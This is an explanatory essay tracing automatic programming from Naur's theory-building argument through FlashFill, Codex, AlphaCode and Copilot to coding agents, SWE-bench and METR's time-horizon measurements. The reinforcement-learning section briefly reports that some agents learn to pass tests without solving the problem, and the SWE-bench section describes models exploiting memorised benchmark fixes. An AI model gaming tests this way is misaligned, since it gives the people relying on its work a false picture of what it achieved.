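Peter Naur, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is. They can also see which existing part of the program a requested change resembles. Naur held that the program text and its documentation, however thorough, never contain all of this understanding.

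His main evidence is the story of a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the program text, extensive design documents and the right to ask the first group for advice. In several major cases it proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

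Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it continues to run. He thought new programmers could never recover the team's theory of the program from the documents alone, and would usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem again.

The compiler story supports a weaker conclusion than this. The second group was capable and motivated, but it failed to use facilities that, according to Naur, the documents discussed at length. A reader with more patience or a better memory might have used them. Other knowledge is never written down, for example that a strange rounding rule exists because one large customer insisted on it in a phone call. No newcomer, human or machine, can work that out from the program text.

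Naur also argued that changing a program well requires recognising that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as none could describe how people recognise faces or tunes. This counts against a machine that follows written rules, but much less against one that learns from examples, which is how computers now recognise both faces and tunes.

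### The "cocktail party" description

During the 1980s, a new wave of research tried to store programmers' knowledge in a form that computers could use. By the end of the decade, the researchers had reduced their aim from replacing programmers to assisting them, according to *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023). Charles Rich and Richard Waters had worked on one such assistant, the Programmer's Apprentice, at MIT. Their paper *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992) presented and then rebutted what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field.

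The description starts with "There will be no more programming." A user who knows only her own business writes a brief statement of what she wants, and a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program. The system is end-user oriented (the people who need the software use it directly), general purpose (it works equally well in every field), and fully automatic (it needs no human help).

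Rich and Waters first objected that a system that knows only about programming wouldn't understand the request. When a large company needs new accounting software, a manager writes a short, vague request, an accounting expert turns it into detailed requirements, an analyst turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Each knows enough about the previous person's field to understand what they wrote. A brief request works only if the reader can fill in what the writer leaves out, so a system that takes requests from anyone would have to be an expert in every field. Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was close to this. Existing projects therefore gave up one of the three features: they served programmers instead of end users, kept to one narrow field, or left part of the work to people.

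Any listener, including a human programmer, needs knowledge of the subject to understand what is being communicated. No machine could have enough of that knowledge in 1992, but this was a limit of machines at the time.

Their next objection was that no statement of requirements can be complete. A simple one for a cash machine might say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and takes the money. This leaves out the screens, the printed receipts, what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, and how fast the answer must come. A complete statement would list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer and the telephone lines, and say what should happen in each case. The bank also wants the program to be efficient, easy to change and not too expensive, and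 these goals conflict.

Some people compared requirements to a legal contract, which binds both sides to exactly what it says. Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both parties act in good faith, because a party determined to cheat can always do so without breaking the letter of the agreement.

In the cocktail party description, the user also states her wishes once and then waits. Rich and Waters thought this was in many ways the description's worst fault. Users begin with a vague idea, find out what they want by seeing early versions, and want something else a year later. They also want advice, for instance that relaxing a requirement slightly would allow a much faster program. An automatic system would therefore have to hold a dialogue with users and explain its assumptions so that they could correct them.

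Finally, Rich and Waters expected users to become programmers. Spreadsheets had freed office workers from relying on programmers, as promised. But a worker with a complicated spreadsheet had to find mistakes in it and adapt it when the business changed, which is much like maintaining a program. Rich and Waters expected that people would also have to debug and maintain whatever they typed into an automatic programming system. They also thought that people would use most of the gains in productivity to attempt larger programs.

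Spreadsheets are good evidence about tools that do exactly what the user enters. If a formula leaves out the last row of a table, the spreadsheet calculates the wrong total every month until somebody notices. A system that flagged the missing row would spare the user some of a programmer's work, but she would still have to know whether the row belonged in the total.

### Programming in English

A dialogue of this kind would have to take place in ordinary language. Rich and Waters wrote that conversation in natural language was "far beyond the current abilities" of artificial intelligence, so it wasn't a major topic in their field. They thought it would be valuable mainly because an English speaker can use thousands of words without defining them, and can begin with a description that is almost right and correct it as she goes. They considered the fact that people already know English a less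 important reason.

Edsger Dijkstra (1979) thought programming in ordinary language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal notation is a privilege rather than a burden, because a few simple rules exclude most kinds of nonsense, whereas nonsense in ordinary language easily goes unnoticed. In his account, mathematics stagnated in ancient Greece because it relied on words and pictures, and advanced in Europe once people such as Descartes and Leibniz had designed good symbols. He also rejected the assumption that people have less to do when machines do more, since changing how the two communicate can increase the work for both. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

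Rich and Waters described how difficult it was to make programs that could discuss with users what they wanted. Language models can now hold such conversations, so that obstacle has gone, but Dijkstra's point that English is vague still applies. A shop owner who asks for "a discount on orders over $1,000" leaves unclear whether that amount includes sales tax, even if the machine understands English. But shop owners have always stated their wishes in English, and programmers have turned them into formal notation. Dijkstra's argument shows that somebody or something must do this conversion carefully. It leaves open whether a machine could do it, keeping the formal text for its own use and asking the owner whenever her request is ambiguous.

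### Filling gaps and asking questions

The argument from incomplete specifications depends on two premises. The first is that no statement of requirements settles every detail, which the cash machine example makes hard to deny. The second is that a machine can do only what the statement settles, so a person has to program the rest. This is true of compilers and theorem provers. QA3, for example, could use only the axioms that Green gave it.

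Human programmers have never received complete specifications, and they still produce working software. They know roughly how shops and banks operate, make reasonable assumptions about what nobody mentioned, and ask when a choice seems important. A machine with equally broad knowledge could do the same. Rich and Waters themselves wrote that an automatic system, like a human programmer, would have to make "a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of the requirements". In 1992 this was a reason to think that full automation was far away, but it also describes what a machine would need to achieve it, which doesn't include a complete specification.

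Good guesses don't entirely remove the difficulty. If a program depends on 200 unstated decisions and the system makes 98% of them as the owner would have, four will be wrong, and nobody will know which. Human programmers guess wrong too, but they often learn about the business over years and hear the complaints. The owner also can't state some of her preferences in advance, because she forms them only when she sees the program at work. A system that builds a trial version in minutes can let her do this sooner, but she still has to form those preferences herself.

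The owner, rather than a programmer, then has to be available, and her time is limited too. Asking her about all 200 decisions would take more than three hours at one minute per question, so the system also has to judge which ones she would care about.

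## Programs written by trained models, 2011–2022

Deductive synthesis needed a formal specification, which few people can write, but many more can give an example of what they want. Users of Microsoft Excel posted a few cells of messy data on help forums, along with the results they wanted, and an expert replied with a small program. If the program failed on other rows, the user posted another example, and the exchange could take days. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) replaced the expert with an automatic search for the program.

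### A column of phone numbers

Gulwani's system, which became known as FlashFill, searches for programs in a deliberately small language for handling text. A program in this language can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces, repeat a step and choose between cases. The program identifies the part to copy by a pattern, such as "the second number" or "everything from the first digit to the end".

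Suppose a user wants to tidy a column of phone numbers and gives one example, in which (425)-706-7709 becomes 425-706-7709. A huge number of programs fit that example. One prints 425-706-7709 whatever the input is. Another copies "425" and then "-706-7709" in one piece. A third copies the three numbers separately and inserts its own hyphens.

The system can store all these programs without listing each one. There are 2,048 ways to cut the 12 characters of the result into consecutive pieces, but only 78 possible pieces. For each piece, the system records every way to produce it, and any chain of pieces that makes up the whole result is a program.

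The user then adds another example, in which 510.220.5586 should become 510-220-5586. The system builds the same kind of set for this row and keeps only the programs in both sets. This eliminates the program that always prints the same number, and those that copy hyphens from the input, because the new input has none. Programs that copy the three numbers and insert the hyphens remain.

If another row contains only 745-8139, and the user wants 425 as the default area code, no single chain of pieces fits every row. The system then groups the examples and searches for a condition that separates the groups, in this case whether the input contains at least three numbers. This condition becomes an "if" in the program.

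Several programs usually fit all the examples. The system ranks them by simplicity and highlights any cell where they give different results, so the user knows which cells to check. On more than 100 problems, mostly from forums and Excel's developers, the search took less than 0.1 seconds on average, and no problem needed more than four rounds of examples. Microsoft included the feature in Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it in a review article as a first mass-market product of this kind of programming.

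A program that fits the examples may still follow the wrong rule. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to add up the visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". The language had no pattern for that word, but the tool gave the right results because only those pages had six slashes in their addresses. A page one folder higher would have counted as zero. The language also couldn't express tasks that depend on meaning, such as finding the day of the week for a date.

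### Learning which operations to try first

FlashFill was fast partly because its language was narrow. If a program has *T* steps and *C* operations to choose from at each step, the number of candidate programs grows roughly as *C* to the power *T*. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) used a neural network to reduce *C*. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, and training corrects them slightly after each example.

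DeepCoder wrote programs that process lists of numbers. One of its examples had this input and output:

- Input: −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11
- Output: −12, −20, −32, −36, −68

The output numbers are all negative multiples of 4, listed from highest to lowest. This suggests a program that keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The network learned such associations from programs that the researchers had generated and run automatically. It estimated the probability that the program used each of 34 operations.

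An ordinary search then tried programs made from the most probable operations, and added others if it found nothing. A bad prediction slowed the search but didn't make it accept a program that failed the examples. If ten of the 34 operations are enough, there are about 130 times fewer four-step programs to search. In tests with three-step programs, one search method needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds per task to solve 60% of the tasks without the network's predictions, and 27 milliseconds with them.

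DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the whole program itself, one piece at a time, but it was competitive with the other methods only for programs of one or two steps. They didn't rule out that a better network could succeed.

### Writing a program one token at a time

Language models made this approach work. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It divides text into tokens, such as words, parts of words or symbols, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Source code is text too, and programmers had published an enormous amount of it on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

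Suppose a programmer at the shop's software firm types the following in Python, a popular programming language:

```
def discount(total):
    """Return 5% of total if it is greater than 1000, otherwise 0."""
```

The text in quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers. The model might give high probabilities to `if` and `return` as the next token. The system chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the function is complete. After `if`, the most probable next token may be `total`, then `>`, then `1000`. If the model gives `>` a probability of 90% and `>=` 8%, the same request will occasionally produce `>=`, the mistake in the shop's original program.

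Models can write code from English descriptions instead of formal specifications because public code contains many comments and function names next to code that does roughly what they describe. To predict that code well, a model has to learn how the descriptions correspond to it. It also learns what programmers usually do when a description leaves something out, so it can fill in a plausible choice.

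Unlike Green's method, a language model does not prove that its programs are correct. It produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, which can include common mistakes. People therefore had to judge the programs by testing them.

### Codex and the HumanEval test

The AI company OpenAI created Codex by further training models from its GPT family on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public projects (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

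To test Codex, OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub contained solutions to many existing problems, and the model could have seen those solutions in training. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. The largest Codex model solved this problem in about 17% of its attempts, compared with 90% for a problem that asks for 1 to be added to every number in a list.

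GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model without this extra training on code, solved none of the HumanEval problems. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, and Codex-S, a version trained further on correct, self-contained functions, solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one correct solution for 77.5% of the problems.

This measure is called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, the researchers generated *n* programs, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

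pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs come from the *n* − *c* failures. If 3 of 10 programs pass, the result for *k* = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The score for the whole test is the average over all problems.

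A high pass@100 is useful only if something can pick out the correct program. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when tests identified a correct program among its 100 attempts, but 44.5% when the researchers chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) also points out that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

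Codex had trouble with instructions that combined several simple steps. Each additional step, such as "remove every third character", cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. In one example, the docstring said to subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and Codex did so only for `x`. Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code it had to continue contained subtle mistakes, even if the instructions asked for correct code. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had completed an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

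Within about three years, HumanEval had become too easy to measure much further progress. By November 2023, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) listed scores of 47.0% for a later OpenAI model and 69.5% for a model that anyone could download, both with one attempt per problem. By mid-2024, the leading models solved about nine in ten problems.

### AlphaCode and programming competitions

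HumanEval problems mostly describe the method to use, so solving them is close to translating English into code. In programming competitions, contestants also have to find the method. They typically get about three hours for five to ten problems, and a server runs their programs on hidden tests.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem solved by AlphaCode, a system from the AI company DeepMind. Someone types a string of letters but may press Backspace in place of any letter, and the program must decide whether this can produce a given second string. Typing "ababa", for instance, can produce "ba" but not "bb". AlphaCode's solution compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves to the previous letter in each. Otherwise it skips two letters of the typed string, the one that Backspace replaces and the one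 it deletes.

AlphaCode relied on making a very large number of attempts:

1. A language model, trained on code from GitHub and then on competition problems, wrote up to a million programs for each problem. Half were in Python and half in C++, and the system varied the prompts to make the programs more diverse.
2. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which was about 99%. For about one problem in ten, no program passed.
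3. Another model invented additional inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by the outputs they gave. It didn't need to know the correct outputs for this.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest groups made sense because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

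Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's participation in ten contests from December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition website. On average, it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. Its estimated rating was higher than those of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. The researchers suggest that stronger contestants enter more often, which would explain the difference. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), the founder of Codeforces compared AlphaCode to a "promising new competitor".

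AlphaCode solved more problems when it generated more programs for each one, but the gains diminished. On a separate set of problems, it solved 21.0% with a thousand programs per problem and 34.2% with a million. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of programming problems, 30% or more of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They added tests to their own collection, which reduced this share to 4%.

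AI systems now beat the best human contestants in programming competitions. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions and solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists in the algorithm division solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in that division. At the International Olympiad in Informatics in August 2026, the best of nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27 out of 600, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 on the same problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. Like AlphaCode,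 it generates many solutions, but it also uses feedback to improve them.

Competition problems come with a precise statement and a set of tests that show whether a program is correct, while a shop owner who wants software to handle a returned $200 item supplies neither.

### The first Copilot

GitHub (2021) launched a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant based on a descendant of Codex, on 29 June 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the rest of the line or a whole function, which she could accept, change or ignore. It could also suggest tests, and code for using a library she didn't know.

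The first version of Copilot saved programmers typing and searching the internet for answers. The programmer still decided what to build, divided the work into functions, checked each suggestion and ran the program. On the five-level scale from the first section, Copilot's role was decision support. Unlike today's coding agents, it couldn't run the code it wrote, read the error message and try again.

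GitHub called Copilot a "pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers working together at one computer. It expected the tool to make engineers more productive and perhaps make the profession easier to enter, according to ITPro's *GitHub Copilot is an AI tool*. On launch day, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that hundreds of its developers were already using Copilot every day, Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported.

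Critics worried about security, education and the licences of the code Copilot was trained on, which often require credit to the original programmer. The Codex paper supported the security concern. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for code to set up encryption, the results frequently used clearly insecure settings, and larger models weren't reliably better. On copying, the paper cited a study in which fewer than 0.1% of the generated pieces of code appeared to match the training data. Teachers had to consider what beginners should still learn, and computing educators discussed the effects on teaching in *Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022).

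Chen and colleagues at OpenAI expected Codex to reduce the cost of software only somewhat, since coding is just part of an engineer's day. They wrote that even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't reduce the labour cost of writing code to zero, because people would have to describe precisely what they wanted and review the result. They thought better tools might make programmers more efficient or displace some of them, but might also produce more and sloppier code, so that the time saved in writing it went into reviewing and testing.

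They thought the long-term effects could be substantial, and suggested that their findings might lead researchers and policymakers to reconsider whether AI could replace highly skilled workers such as software developers. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates had put developers at low risk of automation.

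## Agents that carry out whole software tasks, 2023–2026

The first Copilot could only suggest code, and the programmer had to run it to find out whether it worked. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. The model produces only text, and a program around it, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the commands in that text. For example, if the model writes a command to search the project for a word, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next command.

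### One bug report, from search to fix

Django, a free toolkit for building websites in Python, once had a bug that let a username end in a line break. The name "anna" and the name "anna" followed by a line break look identical on most screens, so two people could appear to have the same name. Someone reported that Django's username validator allowed this. Given the report, an agent might work as follows:

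1. It searches the project for "UsernameValidator" and finds a file with two versions of the check, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols from beginning to end.
2. It reproduces the fault with a short script that submits "anna" and a line break. Django accepts the name, so the report is right.
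3. It edits the code. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text but also the place just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end. The agent replaces `$` with `\Z` in both versions.
4. It runs the script again, and Django now rejects the name. The agent adds this case to the project's tests and runs all the tests for user accounts.
5. If a test fails, it reads the error message, works out what went wrong and revises the change.

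AlphaCode discarded programs that failed, whereas an agent can learn from a failure and repair the same program. This ability matters more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it also notices and corrects half of its mistakes, it leaves no mistake uncorrected 61% of the time.

The agent can also stop too early. If it corrected only the first version of the check and tested that version with the reported example, the fix would seem to work.

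### Learning from whether the tests pass

Public code rarely includes the searches, failed attempts and error messages that led to it, so a model that has only learned to continue such code has seen few examples of this loop. AI companies therefore also use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score, called the reward. For coding, they can take an old bug that has tests for the correct fix, let the model try to fix it several times in separate copies of the project, and run the tests on each result. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

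A common method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts, including searches and test runs, more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to label the good steps, because over thousands of tasks a helpful habit, such as reproducing a fault before editing the code, will be more common in successful attempts. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that task, so developers need tasks that it solves only some of the time.

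Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the solutions, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A reward based on tests doesn't measure anything the tests don't cover, such as whether colleagues can understand the code, and some agents learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

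### SWE-bench, from 2% to 81%

Each HumanEval problem required writing a single function. In 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems that each required changing an existing project. Each came from a bug report or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 public Python projects, including Django.

The model receives the report and the project as it was before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change hasn't broken something else. A solution counts only if every test passes.

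In the original experiments, a search program selected files that seemed relevant and the model wrote its change in a single pass. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. In 2024 the same research group built SWE-agent, which let a model search, edit and run code in a loop. GPT-4 solved about 12.5% of the problems with SWE-agent, compared with about 1.3% in a single pass, so most of the gain over Claude 2's result came from the loop rather than a better model.

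Some of the problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a model. The top score reached 74.9% in 2025 and then rose only six points, to 80.9%, in about six months.

In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress and stopped reporting scores on it. One reason was that many of its tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests called a new function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name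 failed. In another, the description covered one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models were already scoring close to that.

The other reason was that models had been trained on problems and their solutions. The 12 projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identification number of the username bug, one of the 500 problems. It reproduced details of the report and the exact change from `$` to `\Z`, with the line numbers.

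Such knowledge can also help a model pass an unfair test. In one problem, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the description. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had added this setting.

Prior exposure doesn't explain the whole rise from 2%, because most of the fixes were already public when Claude 2 was tested. But later models may have memorised more of them, and nobody has measured how much this contributed to the rise. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less evidence of memorised answers. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

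### Would the maintainer merge it?

A change can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR (2026) had maintainers review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR noted that, unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

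Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, based a test called FrontierCode on whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version in June in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest problems, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). The test checks the agent's change with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the project's maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions.

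Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. More than 20 experienced maintainers prepared the tasks from their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. The prompts leave out things that a good colleague would infer. One criterion is that an agent told about a bug in one place should also find and fix the same bug in similar code, as in the two versions of Django's username check.

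Models that seemed close together on the previous version were far apart on this one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The score is an average across the model's changes, not the share that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for all the criteria. At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes therefore met every essential criterion, because the average can't be higher than that share.

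Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people judge such products, but the way the tasks were prepared addresses several complaints about SWE-bench. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, partly because the reviewers found faults in the original. An agent that helped check the tasks found a security hole in one of these merged changes.

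Tests based on public projects may still end up in training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task could change this figure by several points.

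A high general ranking doesn't guarantee good results in software. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, came first on a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A score of 49% on one test and 81% on another can't be compared directly, and each test loses its value once models solve most of it. In March 2025, METR proposed a scale, called the time horizon, that could continue as tasks got harder. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

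METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. For some tasks without a reliable time, METR uses estimates. Agents then attempt each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

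METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the fraction is 1/2. The number *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes. The length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points imply a *k* of about 0.8, and the curve then gives the following:

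| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve reaches 99% success at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care more about horizons near 99% than about the 50% horizon.

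The 50% figure is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

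### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon, the time people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success, had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best model's horizon was about an hour when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. By the end of the year it had risen to 4 hours 50 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein.

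The measure then began to run out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that took people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May it warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable, even with the added tasks.

For its November update, METR added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. If success rates still fall with task length as they did for GPT-5, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about five hours at 80%.

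The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as individual people's times differ. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47% longer. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

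Multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some past progress look easier than the chart suggests, but not the increase from one hour to 27, because outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes the relationship was close to the one METR assumes.

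### Work that no program can score

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR says the people it times are like new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. An employee who has worked on a program for years might need 20 minutes for something that takes a newcomer half a day, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that employee's work.

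METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but remain weaker at them than at coding.

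One explanation for this gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. A human expert can also supply the reward, but an expert who needs an hour to judge each attempt can't judge eight attempts at each of thousands of tasks. Code for the shop's discount rule is easy to score once somebody has written the table of orders and correct discounts, but it is much harder to score whether the new settings page is convenient for the manager.

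### Half-day tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies use agents on their own work, which is seldom scored automatically. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks from its researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

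The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly means reading measurements and recognising that something is wrong. Serving code has to be fast and work with a large existing system, and mistakes may show up only under heavy use, which could explain part of the difference.

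OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't measure the agents' ability alone. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks suited them.

These results are far below what METR's 27 hours might suggest. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks about a tenth that long. When an agent needs help, though, someone who answers one question or corrects one misunderstanding may still save most of a day. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over an earlier six-month period required at least one human intervention.

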